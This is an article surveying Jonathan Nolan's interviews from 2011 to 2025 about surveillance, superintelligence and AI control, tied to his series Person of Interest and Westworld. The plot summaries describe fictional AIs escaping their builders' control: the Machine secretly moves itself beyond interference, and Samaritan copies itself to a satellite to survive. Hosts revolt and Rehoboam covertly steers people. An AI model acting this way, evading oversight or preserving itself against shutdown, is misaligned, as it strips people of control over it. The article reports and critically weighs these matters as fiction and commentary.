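# Jonathan Nolan's interviews on superintelligence and the control of AI

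## Nolan, his two series and the interviews

Jonathan Nolan is a screenwriter, director and producer who created the television series *Person of Interest* (CBS, 2011–2016) and, with Lisa Joy, *Westworld* (HBO, 2016–2022). Both series follow artificial minds that break free of the people who built them. In interviews about the shows, Nolan often talked about real AI. He thought powerful systems were near and dangerous, and that people might lose control to one without noticing. The interviews run from the summer of 2011, shortly before *Person of Interest* premiered, to May 2025.

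Nolan came to television from film. The Los Angeles Times' *'Dark Knight's' Jonathan Nolan takes his tales to TV* (2011) credits him with writing *The Prestige*, *The Dark Knight* and *The Dark Knight Rises*, all directed by his older brother Christopher, and with the short story behind *Memento*. Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan's 'Person of Interest' predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025) adds *Interstellar*, but wrongly credits him with the screenplay of *Memento*, which Christopher wrote. The error is small, but Semafor is also the main source for which AI experts Nolan talked to.

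Nolan and Greg Plageman were the showrunners of *Person of Interest*, the producers in daily charge of its writing and production. Plageman had worked on the police dramas *NYPD Blue* and *Cold Case*. The two gave many of their interviews together.

### *Person of Interest*

In the story, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, a reclusive billionaire programmer named Harold Finch builds the US government a system that can predict terrorist attacks. The characters call it the Machine. It analyzes phone calls, emails, other electronic communications and surveillance camera footage to identify people who are planning to kill. Smithsonian magazine's *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society* points out that the Machine relies on phone networks, GPS satellites and cameras that are already part of everyday life.

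The only output is a social security number, the identifier that the US government issues to nearly everyone in the country. The number belongs to somebody who will soon be involved in a killing, but the recipient cannot tell whether that person is the victim or the killer.

Nolan admitted that this was handy for a weekly thriller, but he also had another reason for it. He told Smithsonian magazine in October 2013 that he took much of the mechanism from Admiral John Poindexter and Total Information Awareness, a US government project to search personal data for signs of terrorism. Nolan asked how someone who built such a system conscientiously could be sure that officials would not use it against political rivals or to sort Americans by their opinions. The simplest solution seemed to be a black box, in which software reads everything, no human does, and only the answer comes out. He compared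 it to Gmail, whose users put up with a machine reading their mail to place advertisements because Google promised that no person would read it.

Two years earlier, in Gizmodo's *Jonathan Nolan tells us why Person of Interest embraces the surveillance technology*, he had explained the number a little differently. He traced it to Poindexter's argument that the best way to protect privacy under total surveillance was to track people by number. Social security numbers were the ones already in use. The two explanations are compatible, but they describe different protections. Using a number in place of a name hides who the person is, though a social security number does this badly because an official can look it up. The black box provides the protection that matters in the story by keeping everything else the Machine knows from its owners.

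The government wants the Machine only for terrorism, so the Machine sends the numbers that bear on national security, called "relevant", to a secret government programme whose agents act on them. Every night it deletes the "irrelevant" numbers, which point to ordinary murders. Finch has kept access to these through what Nolan described to Gizmodo as a "gossamer thread" that yields a tiny bit of information when tugged. He hires John Reese, a former soldier and CIA operative who is presumed dead, to find the person behind each number and prevent the killing. Two New York detectives, Joss Carter and Lionel Fusco, eventually help them.

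A longer plot develops alongside the weekly cases. In the second season, viewers learn that the Machine has become sentient and has secretly arranged to be moved to an undisclosed place, where nobody can interfere with it. In the third season, it directs the team more openly and speaks through Root, a hacker who reveres it.

The third season also introduces Samaritan, a rival AI. A former classmate of Finch's developed it at the National Security Agency (NSA), but Congress shut the project down after the Machine was finished first. Decima Technologies, a private intelligence company run by John Greer, a former British spy, obtains it. Samaritan lacks the restrictions Finch put on the Machine. Its operators can aim it at chosen targets, and it will remove people it considers disruptive before they have done anything.

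Nolan's model for this turn was the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which an American defence computer discovers a Soviet counterpart. He named it in Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is*, where he also mentioned the spread of the atomic bomb from one country to several. After that, he said, the writers "couldn't resist the possibility of a second Machine."

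During the fourth season the team lives in hiding while Samaritan reshapes society, sometimes violently. The two AIs meet once, through human proxies, and disagree about whether people do better with free will or with firm guidance. In the fifth season Finch releases Ice-9, a computer virus that will destroy Samaritan but also the Machine and much of the world's computing. Samaritan tries to survive by sending a copy of itself to a satellite. Reese dies on a rooftop making sure a copy of the Machine gets there too. The Machine's copy destroys Samaritan's, returns to New York about a week later and calls a surviving team member on a payphone, leaving the Machine free among people who trust it when the series ends.

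### *Westworld*

Nolan and Joy adapted *Westworld* from Michael Crichton's 1973 film of the same name. Rich visitors to a Wild West theme park act out fantasies, many of them murderous or sexual, on humanlike robots called hosts, which cannot hurt the guests. After each use, staff repair the hosts and wipe their memories. Then an update adds "reveries", small gestures that let some hosts reach memories that should have been wiped, and these hosts become conscious. At the end of the first season, one of them shoots the park's director in front of his guests, and an uprising follows. Later seasons move outside the park, where another AI, Rehoboam, has been steering people's lives without their knowledge. By the fourth season the hosts control the humans, and the story ends with humanity close to extinction. Nolan said in Gizmodo's *Forget Skynet* that the AI in *Person of Interest* "is not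 really anthropomorphized at all", whereas the hosts have bodies and their consciousness depends on those bodies.

### Nolan's sources and advisers

Nolan's interest in the subject began with surveillance. He told World Screen's *Exclusive Interview* that he grew up in 1970s Britain, where the authorities were putting up security cameras in response to IRA bombings, and that even as a small child he understood there were more cameras than people to watch them. The same problem arises in *The Dark Knight*, where Batman turns Gotham's phones into one vast listening system to find the Joker, and his colleague Lucius Fox objects that this is too much power for anyone. Nolan told Gizmodo that he wrote that material in 2005. According to Semafor, he understood even then that processing that much data would take neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, but the film had no room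 to explain this. He also asked, speaking to Smithsonian magazine, how responsible somebody would feel for what they had created if they built such a system for one good purpose. The film had little room for that question either, but Finch is more or less the person it describes.

Nolan dates his thinking about AI itself to 2006, when he began writing *Interstellar*. Sciretta notes in *'Interstellar' Writer Jonathan Nolan* that he started it as a project for Steven Spielberg, before moving to television. Audiences who knew *2001: A Space Odyssey* expected a ship's computer to turn on its crew, and Nolan wanted the opposite. He told Semafor that his robots are "just the best of us, loyal, brave, consistent, smart," which is hard to square with a view of him as simply a prophet of doom. While the film was in development, he took the surveillance idea to the producer J.J. Abrams, and it became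 *Person of Interest*.

He also read Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who was working at Google by 2013. Nolan uses some of the terms common in Kurzweil's field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks, and Nolan was making forecasts about it by 2014. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means an AI much more capable than people at nearly everything. The Machine and Samaritan are both ASIs. The singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes unpredictable.

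One idea from Kurzweil's books that stayed with the writers was that the gap between AGI and ASI might be short. Nolan, whose nickname is Jonah, gave his version of it in Press and Appearances' *Executive Producers Jonah Nolan and Greg Plageman Talk Person of Interest* (2013). He started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If a machine's intelligence doubles at a similar rate, then by the time its builders are sure it has caught up with them, it is probably twice as smart as they are. The argument is weak where it moves from transistors to intelligence, because the two need not grow together. In the same answer, Nolan called some of Kurzweil's leaps "highly speculative."

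Semafor reports that Nolan sought out Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind. It says he credits them and his writers' room for the technical foresight of his CBS crime drama. This is the reporter's paraphrase and includes no dates or examples, so it doesn't show which ideas came from whom or whether any of the three changed Nolan's mind.

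It is clearer who helped him on surveillance. Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that the writers went "again and again" to Shane Harris, a journalist who had written a book about Poindexter and the American surveillance state. Plageman told World Screen that Harris had visited the show a couple of times. In Gizmodo's 2014 article *Person Of Interest's Creators Had To Fight For The Show*, Nolan also mentioned a recent dinner at which an unnamed Nobel laureate suggested that AI would be as messy as human intelligence.

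Nolan and Plageman recorded a conversation with Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher known for arguing that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. In his post *Person of Interest DVD* (2014), Omohundro says he was "thrilled" to discuss the future of AI with them for the season 3 disc. The Miami-Dade Public Library System lists the featurette, "The Future of A.I.", at 26 minutes. TheaterByte's review of the set describes the three men discussing what AI might mean and how it relates to the show. Some of the series' other producers have a separate conversation in the same featurette. Omohundro admired the show's treatment of intelligent systems that develop agency and come into conflict, but his post describes a discussion for a DVD extra, which is weak evidence that he advised the writers.

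### What the interviews can show

Nolan was promoting something in most of these conversations. HeyUGuys spoke to him for the disc release of the first season. Marketplace's *Full interview* (2016), with Nolan and Joy, ran two days after Christmas because people with new devices might be signing up for HBO. A showrunner promoting a series has good reason to make its premise sound close to real life. During the fourth season of *Person of Interest*, Nolan told Gizmodo that the show was "not remotely fanciful" and that the newspapers hadn't caught up yet. He may well have believed it, but a publicist would also have wanted him to say it.

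Nolan did not always oversell the series. When WBUR asked him in *The Popularity Of 'Westworld' Points To Our Anxiety About AI* (2018) whether AI would develop as it does in *Westworld*, he answered "No, not at all" and called the show a flight of fancy and a parable. This answer deserves somewhat more trust than one that promoted the series.

Joint interviews can also make it hard to tell who said what. World Screen and Smithsonian magazine label every answer with its speaker, so they are safe to use. Gizmodo credits some remarks to Nolan and Plageman together, and these can no longer be separated. Give Me My Remote's *PERSON OF INTEREST Season 4* (2014) names both men in its headline, but Nolan lost his phone signal after a few minutes and Plageman did most of the talking. The *Westworld* interviews need the same care because Joy was interviewed with Nolan for NPR's *'Westworld' Creators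 Explore The 'Dark Thrills' Of The Digital Age* (2016), SlashFilm's *'Westworld' Creators Jonathan Nolan And Lisa Joy*, Marketplace and WBUR.

The most misleading title is *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb*, because it refers to "creators" when only Plageman made the comparison. Dave Maass, a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, interviewed Plageman and several of the actors at San Diego Comic-Con. Plageman compared the race for AI to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and used the phrase "the next great existential risk." Nolan had also drawn on the Manhattan Project, in Gizmodo, but he was talking about companies that hoard personal data and about the fictional second Machine. A reader who merged the two interviews would credit Nolan with Plageman's warning about real AI.

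Nolan made shorter remarks at press tours and conventions. Collider reported on his session at the Television Critics Association tour, where networks present their programmes to reviewers. Gizmodo's *What makes the Machine on Person of Interest a science fiction rarity* covered his answers to reporters at Comic-Con, where he announced freedom as a theme of the third season. Such remarks help date when the makers began to discuss an idea in public, but they are a poor guide to what Nolan thinks should happen outside the show.

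The later appearances are better evidence of Nolan's own views on AI. Ornelas (2024), in *Science vs. Fiction*, reports a Sundance Film Festival conversation between Nolan and the astrophysicist Janna Levin, and Semafor's interview followed in May 2025. Both series had ended, and Nolan spoke about AI itself, without Plageman or Joy sharing the answers. But by 2025 everyone knew that AI had arrived, and that hindsight makes it hard for him to recall accurately what he understood in 2005 or 2006. He seems aware of this, and told Semafor that he "wouldn't credit us with any particular gift for prophecy." The interviews he gave in 2011 and 2014 are stronger evidence of what he believed in those years than his later recollections.

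Much of what Nolan said about AI explains why a character behaves as it does, and a writer can explain a character without agreeing with it. When he told Gizmodo that Greer had concluded "humans make terrible rulers", he was giving Greer's reasons for wanting an AI in charge. He also told Gizmodo that the Machine's mind resembled the CIA of 1959, with one group plotting to kill Fidel Castro while another down the hall courted him. The comparison is a clever way to write a non-human character, but it isn't a basis for predicting how real AI will behave. Nolan described the show to Smithsonian magazine as a mechanism for "posing questions, not supplying answers."

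Finch is a partial exception. Nolan told Gizmodo in 2011 that he was struggling to find the character's voice when his wife, tired of hearing about lost privacy, said, "Just make Finch you blathering on about privacy." Finch's worries about surveillance are therefore probably Nolan's as well. There is less reason to assume that Finch's decisions about the Machine reflect Nolan's views, because the plot required them whether or not Nolan would have made them himself.

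## Whether Person of Interest turned from surveillance to AI

Plageman says *Person of Interest* began as a series about surveillance, and that the writers took up AI once real events had made surveillance familiar. If so, AI may have become prominent mainly because the series needed something new. Nolan says the series was about AI all along, which would mean he had been writing about it since 2011, mostly without using the word.

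The real events were the leaks by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Newspapers began publishing his documents about the agency's mass surveillance in June 2013. The documents revealed PRISM, a programme for collecting data from large internet companies, and television critics quickly compared it to the Machine.

### The reaction to Snowden

Neither Nolan nor Plageman claimed to be surprised by the leaks. In TIME's *The Real Government Data-Mining Program Behind the Machine on Person of Interest*, Plageman joked that they were already printing "Toldja!" T-shirts for Comic-Con, and Nolan said that nobody who had read Shane Harris's book would be surprised by PRISM. In October 2013, Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that he had felt "a mixture of jubilation and horror," and that William Binney, an earlier NSA whistleblower, had been saying the same things in public for years. Nolan joked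 the following summer that the leaks had allowed him to fire his therapist, according to Give Me My Remote's *PERSON OF INTEREST at Comic-Con* (2014).

The show's writers were surprised by how little the public seemed to mind PRISM. Nolan told BuddyTV in July 2013 about a Pew poll in which, as he recalled it, more than half of Americans were not much bothered by the program. The writers had always assumed a massive outcry if the Machine's existence came out, and he said this might turn out to be "the only science fiction aspect of the show."

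Plageman said in the same interview that the show's central dilemma had always been whether privacy matters to people, and that he wanted the coming season to show them ways it could. He also told BuddyTV about a possible story in which a group that cares about privacy learns of the Machine and turns to guerrilla tactics. This sounds like Vigilance, the group that violently opposes surveillance in the third season. So Snowden first gave the writers more material about surveillance, which fits poorly with the idea that he made the subject obsolete.

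Plageman, though, told TIME that they tried to keep the show five minutes in the future, but that reality "got out in front of us a little bit."

### Plageman's "next thing"

At Comic-Con in July 2014, Nolan told Maass that people used to ask whether the surveillance state in the series was science fiction, but that nobody asked after Snowden's disclosures. He then asked, "So what does the show become now?" and went on to talk about AI.

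Nolan chose AI as the season's subject because he thought it had brought the world to a crossroads similar to the Manhattan Project. This time, he argued, the competitors included both governments and Silicon Valley billionaires who were buying up AI companies. He gave DeepMind as an example and said that nobody really knew what was going on there. In the plot, Finch had built an AI that he supposed was sympathetic to humankind, but Nolan pointed out that somebody else might build one without considering whether it would be sympathetic at all. This possibility set up Samaritan as the season's opponent.

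On the Comic-Con panel, Nolan said that the first three seasons were all about the surveillance state and that the fourth would be about AI, according to The Christian Post's *Person of Interest Season 4 Release Date, Spoilers*.

Plageman repeated the explanation when the fourth season began that September. Siegel (2014) reported his remarks on the news site Mashable in *'Person of Interest' Season 4 will tackle big questions about AI*. Plageman said surveillance had gone from a science fiction concept to something everyone knew was pervasive, so the show's makers asked what would come next, something still "a little bit under the table now but clearly imminent." He told Give Me My Remote that the show had been "forced to evolve." He also compared Finch to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, because Finch is also troubled by what he has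 made. Plageman spoke here for "Jonah and I", but Nolan had left the call.

Nolan came closest to this account in 2013, when he responded to comparisons with PRISM. The Paley Center's *Person of Interest* quotes him as saying that "now that reality has caught up to us," the makers aimed to push further into science fiction in the third season. The remark follows the same logic as Plageman's, but it doesn't mention AI or say that the show was leaving surveillance behind. According to Wells's *SDCC 2013* (2013), Nolan explained at Comic-Con that summer why he had created the series by saying "I was interested in surveillance." The clearest statements that the show turned from surveillance to AI all come from Plageman.

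### "Always been about AI"

Nolan made the opposite claim in May 2014, two months before Plageman spoke to Maass. "The show has always been about AI," he said in Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest's Creators Had To Fight For The Show To Include*, where he also forecast human-level AI within years. As evidence, he recalled someone asking very early in development whether the show had to explain where the numbers came from, or whether viewers needed to know there was a machine at all. Nolan said Plageman firmly refused to leave the machine out, because viewers needed to understand that the show was about AI.

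If Nolan remembered this correctly, Plageman insisted before the show aired that it was already about AI, then said in 2014 that AI was its next subject. Plageman may have meant different things, since telling viewers that an AI produces the numbers commits a show to much less than spending a season on what AI might do to the world.

Nolan's other well-known statement on this question is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was talking about the show's format. In The A.V. Club's *The exec producers of Person Of Interest suspect Facebook will destroy the*, he said in 2016 that people perceived the show as having "started out one way and then changed", while for its makers it "was always and remains exactly the same thing." The interviewer had asked whether they always knew that Samaritan was coming, given that the show began as more of a procedural, with a new case each week. Nolan answered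 that he and Plageman had modeled the show on *The X-Files*, with a complete story every week and a bigger one building slowly behind it, and had kept to that formula into the last season. He never said whether they had always planned Samaritan. He did say that they grew more confident in the larger story and that it became more complex as the writers added to it, so the show's subject could have changed a good deal even if the format stayed the same.

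He had given a similar answer to Gizmodo in January 2015, when the interviewer asked whether the show risked losing viewers who had come for something like *CSI*. He said the show was no more or less a procedural than *The X-Files*.

### What CBS knew

Nolan made the strongest version of his claim when he denied that the show's makers had lied to CBS to sneak it onto the air. "We were upfront from the beginning: this is a show about A.I.," he said in TV Insider's *'Person of Interest' Bosses Reflect on the Drama's Journey* (2016).

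Plageman remembered it differently when Entertainment Weekly interviewed him and Nolan for the tenth anniversary of the premiere. He said he knew from long experience what CBS wanted, that he and Nolan were taking the show somewhere else, and that it was almost as if they had slipped in under a disguise. This account comes from a blog's repost of the interview, *Person of Interest Season 5 Home Again Trash Man Xfiles* (2022), in which much of the wording is scrambled but the sense is still clear.

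Nolan again described an open pitch in that interview. When executives asked what the Machine looked like, perhaps expecting a giant robot, he told them that viewers would get to know it through what it was looking at. He also described putting his phone on the table and explaining that the NSA could use it to listen to the meeting, even when it was switched off. He said this amazed everyone. The pitch evidently presented the Machine as more than a plot device, but what Nolan remembers impressing the room was the point about surveillance.

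Gizmodo presented the early question about the Machine as a fight with executives who didn't want the show to discuss AI. The evidence for that is thin, because Nolan, as quoted, attributes the question only to "someone." The anniversary interview describes a similar demand, made after a disastrous read-through of the pilot script. Michael Emerson, who plays Finch, was absent, and Nolan stumbled through the stage directions himself. Somebody then asked the makers to cut the whole Central Park scene in which Finch explains the Machine. Plageman recalled the complaint that the scene was far too long for anyone to sit through. They kept it because they believed Emerson could make it work, and he did.

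CBS also slowed the larger story. The makers first proposed that the fifth episode of the first season be about an NSA analyst who stumbles on the Machine. The network thought it was too soon to take apart a premise that viewers had only just learned, so the episode became the season's twenty-second. Nolan thought the objection was fair.

The friction with CBS over Samaritan came later. Nolan told TV Insider that things "got a little contentious" and described the network's attitude as he saw it: "You can have one invisible, all-knowing character, but then two…" Plageman added that Samaritan stayed a whole season longer than CBS wanted. Nolan argued that a show can't introduce an all-seeing enemy and then throw it away. Both men otherwise called the network supportive or respectful. Plageman thought it mainly wanted new viewers to be able to follow the show, which he found understandable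 when there was no streaming service where they could catch up. CBS seems to have worried more about long, complicated stories than about AI as such. It could have known from the first meeting that the show had an AI without expecting two of them to dominate the plot.

### The early interviews

Nolan's interviews from 2011 are hard to reconcile with his later remark that the makers "make no bones" about AI. That summer he talked to Collider about the security cameras of his childhood and about phones as microphones and location trackers, and concluded that "it's not really a science fiction show. It's more science fact." Two years later he told Comic-Con that he was "unabashed about the fact that it's a science fiction show," according to the Paley Center. He was speaking to television critics in 2011 and to science fiction fans in 2013, which probably explains some of the difference.

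In NPR's *Abrams And Nolan Nab A 'Person Of Interest'* (2011), Nolan and J.J. Abrams took questions from the host and listeners about cameras, credit cards, phones and privacy. AI did not come up. Nolan compared the Machine to the software that credit card companies use to notice unusual purchases, and called it "sort of exactly the same technology." He said the only science fiction question in the show was whether the government was competent enough to have built such a thing.

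He gave Smithsonian magazine a very different answer in October 2013. He said that a machine that could deduce a person's motives would have to be at least as smart as a person, and that this was where the show remained science fiction. The show's premise already required this in 2011, but he described the Machine then as an extension of ordinary pattern-matching software, which makes it sound much less like a mind.

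Nolan may have said little about AI before the first season partly because he didn't want to reveal that the Machine would wake up in the second. He told Collider that he was very interested in how Finch had created the Machine but would reveal it one piece at a time, following Abrams's practice. He gave Gizmodo a hint that year, saying that there were big questions about whether the Machine was good or bad and describing "a Frankenstein story" in which Finch can't turn it off. That hint is the best early evidence for his version. Gizmodo's reporter recalled in January 2014 that at the launch both makers had been reluctant to treat the Machine as a character and had presented it as a more advanced form of the surveillance tools that the government already had.

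*Person of Interest* was already exploring the Machine's sentience in May 2013, a few weeks before the first Snowden stories, so those stories can't have been the reason for it. In Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's Nolan*, published on the day of the second season's finale, Nolan described the Machine as "newly sentient" and joked about its mixed feelings towards its "creator and captor." The previous week's episode had shown Finch trying to disable its growing sentience.

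Nolan was already worried that real technology was catching up with the show. He said in the same interview that people had dismissed the technology in the pilot as nonsensical fantasy, but that the New York police now had data mining, viewers had become blasé about it, and the show would have to "step it up." Nolan made this argument about staying ahead of the news a year before Plageman did, and without mentioning Snowden.

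### What viewers noticed

People outside the production generally saw a change, but they placed it at different points. PopMatters' *This Is the Next World* says the series looked at first glance like "science-fiction-lite", with its treatment of AI beneath the "procedural trappings." In May 2014 a commenter on a forum that focused heavily on AI risk thought the show was becoming quite explicit about real worries over AI, but complained that its makers were still telling a story about privacy and data mining and ignoring what might happen if AI could do research and run industry without people. That October, Omohundro saw AI as the focus of both the third and fourth seasons.

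Some fans disliked the direction of Person of Interest. In the comments under Give Me My Remote's Comic-Con report, one complained that the show was going off the science fiction "deep end" and predicted that its ratings would collapse. Several others were at least as angry about the death of Detective Carter, so the comments are a poor measure of what the audience thought of the show's focus on AI.

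The two accounts are compatible if Nolan was talking about the premise and Plageman about what the episodes mostly covered. A system that can pick out killers from everybody's phone calls has to be some kind of AI, and the show's makers refused to hide that. The early episodes, and the interviews that promoted them, still dealt mostly with who was watching and what happened to the information. AI became a larger part of the story in stages, beginning before the Snowden leaks, so Plageman puts the change too late when he places it after the third season, and he overstates the effect of the leaks. The leaks may well have made the writers bolder, and they certainly gave Plageman a good way to explain the new season to reporters.

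Nolan's description of the show to Smithsonian magazine fits the record better than either man's later version. He said surveillance was "one part of our show" and AI was "another science fiction component" that they would explore in the second half of that season.

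## His warnings and forecasts about real AI

In May 2014, just after the third season of *Person of Interest* finished, Nolan told Gizmodo that he expected "some form of AGI or some roughly human-like form of intelligence" within five to ten years, possibly before the series ended. He added that the makers would be delighted, as long as it wasn't the one that enslaved everybody immediately.

He gave Kate Aurthur of BuzzFeed a similar forecast that year. Semafor quotes him as "pretty confident" that AGI would emerge within ten years. He told Aurthur that he had friends and sources in Silicon Valley, where a couple of very rich people were rushing to reach AGI first. In that interview, AGI meant an AI with roughly human intelligence that industry could use for particular jobs.

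Counting from May 2014, the first forecast covers May 2019 to May 2024, and the second also ends in 2024. The idea that AGI might arrive during the show's run was the first to fail, because the series ended in June 2016 after five seasons. CBS would have had to keep it going for eight seasons to reach the early end of the range.

Nolan also predicted how AI would appear. He compared the viruses, bugs and worms already loose on the internet to single-celled life. He told Gizmodo that at some point they would "cohere", by design or by accident, into something organized enough for people to call it artificial intelligence. Companies instead built the AI systems of 2026 deliberately, by training very large neural networks at great expense.

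### Whether AGI came on time

Semafor's reporter wrote in May 2025 that the ten-year forecast "now seems about right". Whether the forecast is right depends almost entirely on what counts as AGI, which the reporter did not specify.

Nolan's forecast is easiest to meet as he worded it to Gizmodo. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and well before May 2024 anyone with an internet connection could discuss nearly any subject with a machine or have it write a working program. If that counts as a "roughly human-like form of intelligence", he was right with more than a year to spare. But "some form of" and "roughly" are so vague that he could hardly have been wrong.

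The usual meaning of AGI, roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks, is harder to meet. In May 2025, a year after Nolan's range ended, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on visual reasoning puzzles that people can solve. A model with such broad human ability would have scored higher, so it is hard to argue that AGI in this sense existed by May 2024.

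The gap then closed quickly. ARC Prize, which runs the test, put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% on the same puzzles, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). In mathematics, AI has gone well past "roughly human". *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. By this definition, Nolan was perhaps two years early.

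OpenAI's charter defines AGI even more strictly, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Much of that work is physical. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot, and the best of them succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Even in programming, where AI is strongest, it is not fully autonomous. Google DeepMind said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Nolan's date has passed, and AGI as the charter defines it has not arrived.

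Nolan was a television writer with some well-placed acquaintances, but his date still looks much closer than the experts' date at the time, unless the strictest definition is the right one. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, the median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. One good forecast doesn't show that Nolan had a good method, though. His argument from Moore's law was weak, and he was wrong about the worms.

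### The race between companies

Nolan told Gizmodo in 2014 that two massive companies were in "a headlong rush" to build AI, and he named Larry Page of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook. Two years later he told Gizmodo Australia that the pair were in an "arms race" to be first with something like the Machine or Samaritan, and weren't really stopping to think about what could happen when an artificial mind had that kind of power.

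Plageman told Maass much the same in July 2014, in remarks that the previous section wrongly credits to Nolan.

The claim was well founded when Nolan first made it. Facebook had opened an AI laboratory in December 2013, and Google had bought DeepMind the following month. In January 2015 he went further and told Gizmodo that Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters, was full of "black box" companies funded by venture capital. He said nobody knew what they were doing, but he was convinced that all of them were working on machine intelligence. He named none of them, and "all" is surely an exaggeration.

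The race turned out to be real, but Nolan named only some of the leaders. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's newest model third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). OpenAI started in December 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so neither existed when Nolan first described a contest between two men in May 2014, though OpenAI did when he repeated the description in 2016. Zuckerberg's company, now called Meta, is still competing but is well behind. Its Muse Wonder model scored 44 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Page stopped running Google's parent company in 2019.

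Nolan was also right about the money in AI, which he called "enormous" in 2014. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to the Reuters report *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026).

The weakest of these claims is Nolan's statement in January 2015 that the show's premise was real and newspapers just hadn't reported it yet. If he meant mass surveillance, newspapers had been reporting it for a year and a half, and nothing that has come out since supports the other possible reading, that a superintelligence was already working in secret. He probably didn't mean it literally, since in the same interview he called "What if it already happened?" a game he liked to play and said the show's makers loved "playfully predicting the future."

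### Facebook and "artificial stupidity"

By 2016 Nolan and Plageman were talking about Facebook. In the final season, Samaritan turns ordinary people into weapons by sending false information to their phones. Plageman told Gizmodo Australia that this reflected real events, such as a 2014 hoax about an attack on a chemical plant in Louisiana. He said most people got their information from Facebook, which tailored it to each of them. When the interviewer asked whether Facebook was the real villain of the series, Nolan laughed and said, "I think we've been saying that for about five years."

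He made a darker joke to The A.V. Club while explaining why anybody would work for Samaritan. He said its staff believe in what they are doing, just as Facebook's employees don't believe they are working for "the company that will destroy the world," then added that they were. The remark was about how people rationalize their jobs, so it shouldn't be counted as a forecast.

Nolan made the case seriously in 2018, when he appeared in Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* (The Film Collaborative, 2018). *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (Ducharme, 2018) reported that Musk was promoting the film on Twitter that April. The film is some of the best evidence of what Nolan thought in these years, because he was talking about the real world rather than explaining a plot.

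He said that AI wouldn't have to be very smart to disrupt civilization, although people worried about a superintelligent chess master that would outmanoeuvre them. History had shown, he said, that it doesn't take a genius to change the course of events. Facebook was his main example. Its software showed people the news they wanted to see, and he compared it to a mirrored wall that tells each user "you" when asked who is the fairest of them all. Twenty years earlier, he said, most Americans had got their news from three networks that at least tried to get it right, and could largely agree on what was real.

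His other example, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, looks weaker now. The firm used Facebook data to target voters, and Nolan connected it to Donald Trump's election and the Brexit referendum. He hedged with "allegedly" and "if we believe the hype", but he traced both events to software created by a Stanford professor. The professor, Michal Kosinski, says in the same film only that he had described in 2013 what such companies could do and had warned against it. Britain's Information Commissioner later found that Cambridge Analytica had not taken part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries.

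Nolan named two more dangers in the film. One was unemployment, because work gives people a purpose as well as money. He thought a civilization that lost its jobs would soon turn violent. The other was emotional manipulation. He said people would want their AI companions to have a human face, which would make people "depressingly easy" to manipulate. He said he could get someone to like him just by smiling a lot, and that an AI would be much better at it.

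That May, he told WBUR that social media had been "a dress rehearsal for AI", a test of whether people would build it responsibly, and that they had failed badly. In the same interview, Joy said that an intelligence without a body could do more damage than a robot, because people hand over their data to it without expecting any consequences.

A month later Nolan and Joy spoke at E3, a video game trade show. The Verge covered the talk in *Westworld creator on the future of AI* (2018). Nolan said that algorithms were driving more and more of people's lives, and that the data behind them had no conscience. He thought people should talk more about "artificial morality or artificial sanity", and that the thing to be scared of was "artificial stupidity."

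He also said at E3 that "we're a long way out from what the show portrays." This remark doesn't show whether he still held to his 2014 forecast, whose range was due to begin within a year of the remark, because *Westworld* portrays conscious robots that guests can't tell from people. Those would be much harder to build than a computer with human-level intelligence.

### Machines or the people using them

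Nolan's best-known early and late remarks on AI seem to show a change of mind. In 2014 he joked about an AI that enslaves everyone. At Sundance in January 2024, Ornelas reports, he said he was afraid of "humans misusing or being misled by these technologies", not of "Evan Rachel Wood as a robot", a reference to the actress who plays one of the main robot hosts in *Westworld*.

The interviews in between don't support this. He raised misuse by people as early as 2013, when he asked how the builder of a surveillance system could keep officials from turning it on their rivals. His complaint about Page and Zuckerberg was about both reckless people and powerful machines. In the 2018 documentary he warned about "bad faith actors" with access to Facebook's data, and also said that humanity was creating "a new life form on Earth." Sixteen months after Sundance, he told Semafor that people were living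 "before the emergence of another sentient species on our planet", and that it was happening right now.

Nolan expressed both worries throughout his interviews, but his emphasis shifted with the news and the interviewers' questions. He talked much more about social media from 2016 to 2018, when newspapers were also covering it much more. What he called "artificial stupidity" doesn't fit neatly under either worry, because a news feed that maximizes attention can do harm without being intelligent and without anyone wanting the result.

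In these later interviews, Nolan expressed excitement about AI as well as concern. At Sundance he called the technology "equal parts horrifying and exciting" and said he was torn between wanting to protect people from it and wanting to see what it could do. His enthusiasm did not extend to screenwriting. When Semafor asked whether he used AI to write or give notes on screenplays, he said "Oh God, no" and called doing so crossing the Rubicon.

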